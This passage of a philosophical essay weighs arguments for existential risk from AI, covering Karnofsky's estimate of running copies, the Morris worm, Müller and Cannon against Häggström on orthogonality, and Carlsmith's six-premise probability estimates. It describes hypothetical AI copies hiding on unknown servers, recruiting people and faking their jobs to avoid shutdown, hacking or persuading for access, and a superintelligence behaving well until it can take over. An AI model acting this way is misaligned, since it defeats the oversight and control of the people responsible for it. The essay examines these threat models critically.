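| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | 3.2 million |
| 10^26 | 10^14 | 32,000 |

The computation needed to run a copy, as given in the first row, is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says that the central estimates for both training and running would give even more copies. If engineers found a way to train a human-level AI with less computation, the estimated number of copies would fall, because the owner would have used fewer computers. If training took 10^26 operations, there would be about as many copies as people in a large company, rather than a large country. The owner could still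 rent more computers, so the real limit would be the world's supply of suitable hardware, and the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to that supply.

The estimate also depends on time. If training took three months, the same computers could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, but only for three months. The estimate also assumes that computing power is the only limit, but memory or electricity might run out first.

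A large number of copies is also less of a threat if they all have the same weaknesses. The models that took *Humanity's First Exam* tended to repeatedly fail particular families of questions. Three hundred million copies of one of these models would probably all misread the same neon sign, so a human defender who found one trick that worked could use it against every copy.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they could get hold of computers that we wouldn't know to switch off. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or stay on a company's servers and pretend to do their jobs. He admits that this is speculative. It also calls for skills that few remote workers have, because someone who writes excellent code may be hopeless at organising a conspiracy. The copies would also have to communicate constantly without anyone noticing, since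 groups of people who couldn't communicate did no better than individuals in the ant experiment.

Each copy therefore needs only the ability of a skilled professional, which is much less than Bostrom's argument requires. The copies as a group still have to outdo human institutions, so Karnofsky's argument requires about the same overall ability as Bostrom's, though machines might reach it in a different way.

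### Harm without general intelligence

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It got in through a few known flaws and by guessing common passwords. On each new machine, it checked whether a copy was already running. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep the program out, so he made it ignore the answer one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. By a common estimate, the program reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

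The Morris worm couldn't learn or plan, and by most definitions it was less intelligent than a beetle. To do damage, it only had to copy itself and find the next computer. A mistake by Morris made the damage much worse than he intended, so a machine can be dangerous because of its designer's error rather than its intelligence.

Weapons can be almost as simple. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from around 1990, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the transmitter. It is about as discriminating as a moth that flies into a lamp. Good used a similar example in 1962. Some people had argued that machines can't have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain, and he replied that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated".

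Insect-level machines could kill many people, as real insects already do. Mosquitoes spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, according to the World Health Organization. A mosquito only has to find skin and bite it, and the parasite it transmits causes the disease. A large fleet of drones that carried explosives and found people as well as mosquitoes do could be a terrible weapon if someone built and launched it.

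But such machines seem very unlikely to end humanity's prospects. Mosquitoes have killed people throughout our history without coming close. Thorstad cites growing agreement that even an attempt to kill everyone with all the world's nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. People under attack from drones would shelter, jam the signals and bomb the factories. A machine with an insect's abilities couldn't devise a new plan in response, and its battery would soon run out.

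There are two ways around this problem. A human could supply the plan, but then the threat is a human with a dangerous weapon, and anyone claiming a threat should say so. Or the machines could reproduce. Insects make more insects out of whatever they find to eat, and no machine can do anything similar with raw materials. The Morris worm reproduced only because people had already built thousands of computers it could run on. If engineers ever built a machine that could gather its own materials and energy and copy itself, it might be extremely dangerous without being intelligent. So anyone who uses "insect-level" has to specify whether it includes reproduction. None of the three meanings discussed earlier specifies this for a single machine.

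In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, as well as through the kind of decisive event most writers have imagined, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Smaller harms could accumulate and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. That shock might be modest, just as one failed power station can bring down an electrical grid that is already overloaded.

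Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which each problem makes the others harder to solve. Personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond by increasing it further. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the expected new jobs haven't appeared.

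No single machine in the story has to be better than people at everything, or want to take over. But the tasks require very different levels of ability. Taking over a badly protected refrigerator requires little more ability than the Morris worm had. Writing propaganda that suits one particular reader requires human-level language, and replacing 40% of jobs requires something close to human level across much of the economy. The story is therefore evidence that a catastrophe might not need a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that insect-level machines would be enough.

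The last step, from a weakened society to one that can never recover, is the least secure. Karnofsky thinks civilisation is more robust than this, since it has come through world wars and huge changes in how people live and communicate without seeming to get very close to collapse. That record is reassuring about shocks that come one at a time, but it is weaker evidence about several that reinforce each other. Kasirzadeh gives a coherent explanation of how such harms could spread from one part of society to another, but to make permanent collapse probable, someone would still have to show that the usual ways of recovering, such as rebuilding a grid or voting out a government, would all fail for good.

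### Whether to measure power instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to focus on intelligence, because what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have roughly the same brains as people tens of thousands of years ago but are far more powerful because of their tools and knowledge. This explains why early humans, though already cleverer than gorillas, were no threat to them as a species, a fact that Russell's comparison leaves out. The serious threat to gorillas began when people had guns, chainsaws and a world market for timber.

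If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we can make AI safer by limiting what it has access to, however intelligent it becomes. A mediocre machine that runs a power station has much more power than a brilliant one that can only print answers on a screen. They also expect companies to trust a machine with important tasks only after it has done minor ones well.

The main answer to them is that intelligence can be used to gain power, as humans did when we invented tools like chainsaws. A machine that is good at hacking could break into a company's network without being given access, and one that is good at persuasion may be able to talk someone into giving it a password. Limiting a machine's access therefore works only if it can't find a way around the limits.

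This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal more demanding rather than refuting it. We should record both what a machine can do and what it can reach, then test whether it can use its abilities to extend its reach. Hacking is one of the few ways of extending reach that researchers have measured carefully.

### Direct measures from late 2026

The best public evidence about the ability Good's argument requires is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how often the company's own agents complete research tasks without help. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing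 code for the systems that run finished models.

Part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks the agents are given. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers learn what the agents are good at and delegate more of that, the success rate goes up even if the agents stay the same.

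People also still have most of the important ideas. The researchers on the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited all of its main ideas to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), the agents are still weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and people have to check their work closely.

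Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. Even if agents could do 46% of all research work instantly, the other 54% would take as long as before, so research as a whole would go less than twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that limited computing power could too. AI research involves many kinds of work, so a machine with uneven abilities is a weaker candidate for an intelligence explosion than its best results suggest.

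Outside researchers disagree about how fast agents are improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, find that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. They work at METR, which is best known for charting an exponential rise in the length of task AI can complete. Thorstad said in 2024 that nobody had supplied a trend of this kind. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that figures from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Both findings can be true, but Naam's figures seem the better guide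 to how close an explosion is, because an explosion would have to happen through real research.

Infobae reports that in October, each OpenAI researcher ran agents that did the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Measured by hours of work, machines already outnumber people at OpenAI. This makes the first part of Karnofsky's argument look realistic, but people gave these agents their tasks, so the figures are not evidence that the agents could run a conspiracy.

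The clearest result on hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

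The institute had turned off the safeguards against hacking that the public versions of the models have. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, though no passwords. A real attacker would first have to gain that access, and then avoid or outpace any security team that was watching. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they did in this test.

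The test didn't compare the models with people, so it doesn't show whether they are "human-level" hackers. But a threat argument that includes breaking into a well-protected network depends on whether the machine can break in, and these models could do most of that. The result is evidence for one step in Karnofsky's argument and for one of Bostrom's superpowers. However, Bostrom's machine also has to win after governments have noticed it and started to fight back. The test used a simulated company with nobody defending it, so it doesn't show whether any model could do that.

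## Checking that "intelligence" keeps one meaning

Bostrom's argument depends on both what a machine could do and what it would aim for. The word "intelligence" appears in both parts, and some philosophers think its meaning changes between them.

Suppose a neighbour offers Ruth a free puppy. She reasons that the puppy is free, that free things won't strain her budget, and that the puppy therefore won't either. Her first statement is true only if "free" means "without a purchase price", since puppies need food and vets, while her second is true only if "free" means "without any cost, ever". Both seem true only because she reads "free" differently in each.

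Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. It is easy to spot when the two meanings are unrelated, as with a river bank and a bank that lends money, but much harder when they are close, as with "free" and "intelligent".

### Müller and Cannon's charge

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accused the best-known argument for existential risk from AI of the same mistake. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

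1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

The first premise summarises the intelligence explosion that Good and Bostrom describe. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) explains with a graph in *The Superintelligent Will*. One axis shows how intelligent an agent is, and the other shows its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom holds that almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

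The "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which goals a superintelligence would probably have or how hard it would be to give it good ones.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He shows how little this includes with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain normally, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

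Müller and Cannon call this kind of skill instrumental intelligence, and say that the orthogonality thesis is true of it. But they think the first premise is about general intelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how far it exceeds human performance, so it sounds like a greater degree of human intelligence. They take general intelligence to include reflecting on one's goals, since people do that. They accept both premises if each has its own sense of "intelligence", but then the conclusion doesn't follow, just as it didn't for Ruth's puppy.

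Müller and Cannon find it plausible that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but they say this doesn't solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part. The rest of a system's general intelligence might still lead it to reject a goal that its instrumental intelligence could pursue.

### Two attempts to use one meaning

Müller and Cannon first try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. The second premise then becomes the claim that an agent able to reflect on its goals could still have any goal at all. They find this hard to believe, because people reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them and act on the revised ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. They ask what would stop a machine far more intelligent than us from doing the same.

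A defender could answer that no goal is really better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover. Müller and Cannon reply that people who warn about AI haven't stated or defended this assumption. A defender could also answer that the machine would see what was right but have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible but think it would need a substantial defence of its own.

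Müller and Cannon then try reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs such as AlphaGo already play the board game Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody. AlphaGo looks for good moves, and the game doesn't include the electricity supply or its opponent's bank account. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider situation beyond its task. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

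To test whether a machine could do this and still be purely instrumental, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they apparently also suppose that it could never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can recognise that its power supply is relevant couldn't also recognise that its goal is open to question.

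They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both general enough to make AI an existential risk and narrow enough to rule out ethical reflection. But they concede that very capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say they could be wrong and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating.

### Häggström's reply

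The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within a few months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving goals, and a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would need that skill to turn the whole world into paperclips. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. Even knowledge of ethics could help this machine, for example to predict which arguments would persuade people to give it more steel.

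Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent machine would be able to reflect on its final goal. If it couldn't, humans would be better than it at something important, so it wouldn't be superintelligent. He thinks how often it would reflect on its goal is an open question.

His main point is that the machine would judge a new goal by its current one. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal at that moment is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each will lead to. In most situations, this favors keeping the goal it has.

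Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom gives a less dramatic example, in which an agent adopts the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a deal. In both cases the old goal determines whether the agent adopts the new one.

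Häggström also finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's question about what the Go program could think. When they call some thoughts "not accessible" to the program, they could mean that it can't consider them or that it wouldn't conclude they are true. A superintelligent program could consider any thought that we can, but more intelligence wouldn't make it easier to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström says the program would be right to reject this thought if "negative utility" means "fewer games of Go won".

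This answer depends on what "utility" means. If it means the world's total pleasure minus suffering, the thought that killing everyone has negative utility may well be true, and a superintelligent program would presumably accept it. Häggström replies to this version that the program would have no reason to act on the thought, since its goal is to win at Go. So the two sides disagree about the program's motivation, though they can agree that it would know what killing people does to them.

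### The question about moral truth

Häggström sees one way his argument could fail. There might be objective moral truths (moral realism) that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and, once it has learned them, is compelled to act on. He calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, the paperclip machine would give up paperclips for something better. Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular here, because he assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order would make impossible.

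He doubts the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He points out that the argument concludes only that there is a risk. Suppose someone would otherwise put the risk at 10% and gives the Tall Order a 40% chance of being true. Even if its truth would make us completely safe, the risk falls only to 6%. Its truth might not make us safe, because if the moral truth is that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a machine that acted on it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

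In a later paper, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) argues that even the Tall Order's ingredients wouldn't guarantee a moral machine. Dung examines the third ingredient, which philosophers call moral internalism. Its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. An obvious counterexample is a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" without fully meaning it.

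Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that it wasn't sincere, which wouldn't make it less dangerous. This seems right, and it shows how a claim about the meaning of "moral judgement" can look like a prediction about how machines will behave.

Professional opinion doesn't give the Tall Order much support either. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of these philosophers would hold both. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

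Dung discusses a different way to connect intelligence with morality, the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. That would make a highly intelligent but amoral machine unlikely, though not impossible. As counterevidence, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which engineers can train a program to be excellent at collecting almost any reward they specify, including a pointless one. Some programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles forever because that earned the most points. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether engineers could produce much broader abilities with such a wide variety of rewards.

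*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That is a good reason to expect animals to have certain kinds of goals, but engineers don't have to build machines the way evolution built animals. The argument also doesn't show that the values would be good for anyone else, since a cat's values, for example, are harmful to mice.

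### Which steps succeed

Müller defended the paper in an online discussion. He stressed that he and Cannon had claimed only that they couldn't find a sound version of the standard argument, not that AI poses no existential risk. One critic asked why an instrumentally intelligent machine couldn't improve itself and seize whatever resources it needed. Müller replied that such a machine would be very limited, and that any machine general enough to be an existential risk would be too general for the orthogonality thesis to hold.

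This is the weakest part of the argument, because it treats considering the wider situation and questioning one's goals as the same ability. A burglar who finds the front door locked may remember that the neighbours keep a ladder in their garden. He has considered the wider situation, but he hasn't asked whether he should be a burglar. A Go program that took its power supply into account would be doing the same kind of thing. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already requires success in a wide range of environments, so breadth can be part of instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon are right that AlphaGo isn't dangerous, but what it lacks is breadth, and it could gain that without gaining any tendency to revise its final goal.

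Other critics said that people who seem to change their final goals may only be changing their minds about how to achieve deeper ones. Müller acknowledged that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and that an agent might need some fixed goals to judge anything at all. This concession brings his view close to Häggström's, because if all judgement starts from goals the agent already has, a machine's reflection would start from its own goals rather than ours.

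It is also still fair to demand, as Müller did, that people who describe AI as instrumentally intelligent explain what that means for the machines engineers are building, not just for the ideal agents of decision theory. Häggström's paperclip machine has one final goal and judges every action by it, but a language model trained on human text and then with several kinds of reward may have nothing like that. Dung accepts that it is harder to say what a system's final goal would be if engineers trained it without reinforcement learning.

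In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge Häggström's main step even for ideal agents, denying that a rational agent must preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If the paperclip machine drops its goal, it will make fewer paperclips, but by then paperclips are no longer its goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals. They argue that there is therefore no moment at which it acts irrationally.

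They may be right about what rationality requires, but Häggström's argument requires only a machine that chooses between actions by predicting how well each one serves its present goal. Dropping the goal is one of those actions, and the machine will predict that it leads to fewer paperclips. Whether an AI works like this depends on its design, so we can't settle it by defining "rational". An AI that didn't work like this might change its goals more easily, for better or worse.

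Overall, Häggström's reply answers the charge of equivocation. But an argument can use "intelligence" consistently and still show very little. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, dangerous goals might be possible but unlikely.

People who argue that danger from AI is likely, and not just possible, usually add Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for danger from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes that version.

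### Substituting the definition

Readers can check for equivocation by replacing each use of "intelligence", and of related words such as "superintelligent", with its intended definition and seeing whether every premise is still plausible. The table does this for four definitions. Its verdicts are judgements, and the first premise is open to dispute in every row after the first.

| What "intelligence" means | Superhuman AI is a realistic prospect, and we couldn't control it | Any level of it can go with almost any final goal |
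|---|---|---|
| Skill at one task, such as Go | Not plausible: such programs exist and we control them | Plausible |
| Skill at finding means to given goals in a wide range of situations | Plausible | Plausible |
| That skill, plus the ability to reflect on final goals | Plausible | Plausible if the agent judges new goals by its present ones |
| That skill, plus a tendency to adopt morally better goals | Much less certain | False |

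Müller and Cannon's "general intelligence" could mean either of the last two. Their objection works only if it means the last. But then the first premise needs much more support, because it becomes a prediction that people will build machines that are morally better than us as well as more capable.

With the second definition, the argument becomes longer but clearer. People may well build a machine that is much better than they are at finding means to its goals in a wide range of situations, and they might be unable to control it. Such a machine could have almost any final goal, including one that would lead to human extinction, so it could cause our extinction. In this version people might be unable to control the machine, whereas in Müller and Cannon's first premise they definitely would be. When a critic pointed this out, Müller accepted that the argument might not need the stronger claim.

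Using two different words also helps. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) reserves "intelligence" for pursuing a goal effectively and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon's question then becomes whether a machine intelligent enough to defeat us would also be wise, and nobody could answer that just by defining "intelligence".

The same test applies to sceptics. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Searle wrote that computers have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concluded that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), quotes the passage.

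A reader could easily draw an argument from this that works only if "intelligent" keeps one meaning: AI isn't intelligent, only something intelligent could destroy us, and so AI is harmless. If "intelligent" means "having conscious understanding", the first premise may be true, but the second is far from obvious, since the Morris worm crippled thousands of computers without understanding anything. If it means "skilled at achieving goals", the second premise is more plausible but the first is false, since even Searle accepted that computers could fly planes and win at chess.

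Searle's own argument is more careful than this. He was discussing a superintelligence with malicious motives, and he thought malice had to be conscious to be real. He also accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone they recognised as human. But the machine in Bostrom's argument doesn't need malice, and the paperclip machine has none. Stuart Russell, in a reply that MIRI quotes, says that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a goal that doesn't quite match what people want. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) writes in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger lies in how a machine behaves, whether or not it is conscious.

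Other sceptics compare AI with animals. Landgrebe and Smith, replying to the writer Sam Harris's warning about superintelligence, say it is "forever impossible" to emulate even the intelligence of crows or rabbits in a computer. They may be right, but if so, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network without that kind of intelligence. Anyone who infers from their claim that AI is harmless still has to show that the harm in question requires something a rabbit has and a computer lacks.

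## A threat claim worked through under four standards

An argument can avoid shifting between meanings of "intelligence" by leaving the word out. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) comes close to doing this. Carlsmith says that very little in his argument rests on the term. He describes the machine that worries him by what it can do, so readers can check whether the conclusion still holds for a machine with different abilities.

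### A machine described by its abilities

Carlsmith's machine, which he calls an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware), has three properties. Advanced capability means that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a machine could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

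AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own.

According to Carlsmith, an APS system need not be "human-level AI", a superintelligence or AGI, a term he complains people sometimes use to mean "the big AI thing". His definition still relies partly on the human standard, because it compares the machine with the best humans at some tasks and with ordinary humans in its understanding of power. But each comparison covers a particular ability, so a machine that fails at a task as simple as counting coffee mugs could still qualify. Carlsmith deliberately chose a fairly low threshold and admits that some APS systems might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold could include every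 dangerous system and exclude every harmless one.

### The six premises

In April 2021, Carlsmith asked how likely it was that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%). He based this on forecasts by his colleagues at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion.
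2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%). Many valuable jobs seem to need planning and an understanding of the world, though collections of specialised programs might do those jobs instead.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%). Developers choose systems by how they behave and don't directly control their objectives. On the other hand, ordinary testing should reveal many of the problems.
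4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%). That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents to come first, so this premise requires people to have responded badly to the warnings.
5. The power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

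Multiplying the six estimates gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that AI had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He set no end date for the 2025 estimate and didn't restrict it to the six premises, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2022 one.

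Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the argument. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists 12 published reviews, including one by Thorstad. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low".

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. By May 2023 their combined forecasts were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) but much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They put the overall risk at 1%. Compared with Carlsmith, they thought dangerous systems were more likely to appear but much less likely to cause great harm. Carlsmith moved only a little towards their view, partly because he wasn't sure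 how well superforecasters do on questions about the distant future.

Some of the disagreement may have been about which machine they had in mind. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070 but gave AGI only 40%. One of them submitted two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could have two meanings. Definitions had as large an effect in the survey of AI researchers, whose forecast moved by decades when the question was about occupations instead of tasks.

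### Changing the machine

The table applies Carlsmith's premises to a different machine in each column. The APS column gives his 2021 estimates. The other estimates aren't based on measurements and only illustrate how the standard of comparison affects the result.

| Premise | Insect (illustrative) | Average adult (illustrative) | APS system (Carlsmith, 2021) | Superintelligence (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
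| 1. Possible by 2070 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3. Much harder to build safely | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4. Seeks power and does great damage | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5. Humanity loses power for good | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All six | 0.0003% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
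| All six, if the first is certain | 0.0003% | 1.2% | 8% | 18% |

The insect column is about Karim's beetle-like robot. The first estimate is close to certainty because engineers can already build robots with some of a beetle's skills. The second is high because people will pay for machines that clean floors or inspect pipes. The fourth falls to 1%, which is probably still too high, because the premise requires the robots to seek power and a beetle-like robot has no concept of power. A fleet of faulty robots might do a lot of damage, but that wouldn't meet the premise. The fifth falls to one in a thousand because these robots couldn't change their plans when people began switching them off.

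Under the average-adult standard, the machine does the tasks on Carlsmith's list as well as an ordinary person would. That is easier than beating the best humans at them, so the first estimate rises from 65% to 80%. A machine that had to match an average adult at everything, including walking and counting mugs, might well be harder to build than an APS system, in which case the estimate should fall instead. The fourth estimate drops to 40% because a machine that lies and hacks only as well as an average adult would struggle to deceive the specialists who built it. The fifth drops to 10% because no ordinary person could overpower a government. Most of that 10% reflects the chance that hundreds of millions of copies could do it together.

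Superintelligence is the most demanding standard, and the chance that someone can build one by 2070 falls to 30%. The fourth estimate stays at 65% because two effects offset each other. A superintelligence would be better at getting round people's controls, but it might behave perfectly until it was ready to take over, in which case no trillion-dollar disaster would come first. The fifth estimate rises to 90% because people would have very few ways to stop such a machine once it was working against them. It isn't higher because other machines might help people, or the superintelligence might settle for less than complete control.

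A machine that meets a higher standard is therefore less likely to exist by 2070 but more dangerous if it does. Moving from an insect to an average adult multiplies the overall risk by almost 3,000, because the danger increases far more than the chance of existing falls. Moving from an APS system to a superintelligence barely changes the overall risk, because the fifth estimate becomes 2.25 times as large while the first is divided by about 2.2. Someone who gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of existing by 2070 would see the overall risk fall to 1.8%.

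The bottom row leaves out the forecast about what engineers can build, so Ruth and someone who thinks her machine is centuries away could both accept the 18%. They would then be arguing about dates, which is more useful than arguing about whether "AI" is dangerous.

The third estimate is the same in every column to keep the comparison simple, but it probably shouldn't be. A robot beetle that doesn't seek power is easy to build. But even if the estimate were 100% for the insect, the total would be below 0.001%. For superintelligence, 40% may be too low, and doubling it would raise the total to about 11%.

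The table also contains a small contradiction. Before rounding, the risk is 5.1% for APS systems and 5.3% for superintelligence. But a superintelligence that plans and understands power is also an APS system, so the risk from all APS systems can't be lower than the risk from superintelligence alone. Anyone who accepts the last column should raise some of Carlsmith's estimates. For the same reason, adding the columns together would count some catastrophes twice.

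### What the multiplication can get wrong

Multiplying the estimates is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find that hard to do. Carlsmith warns that they may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

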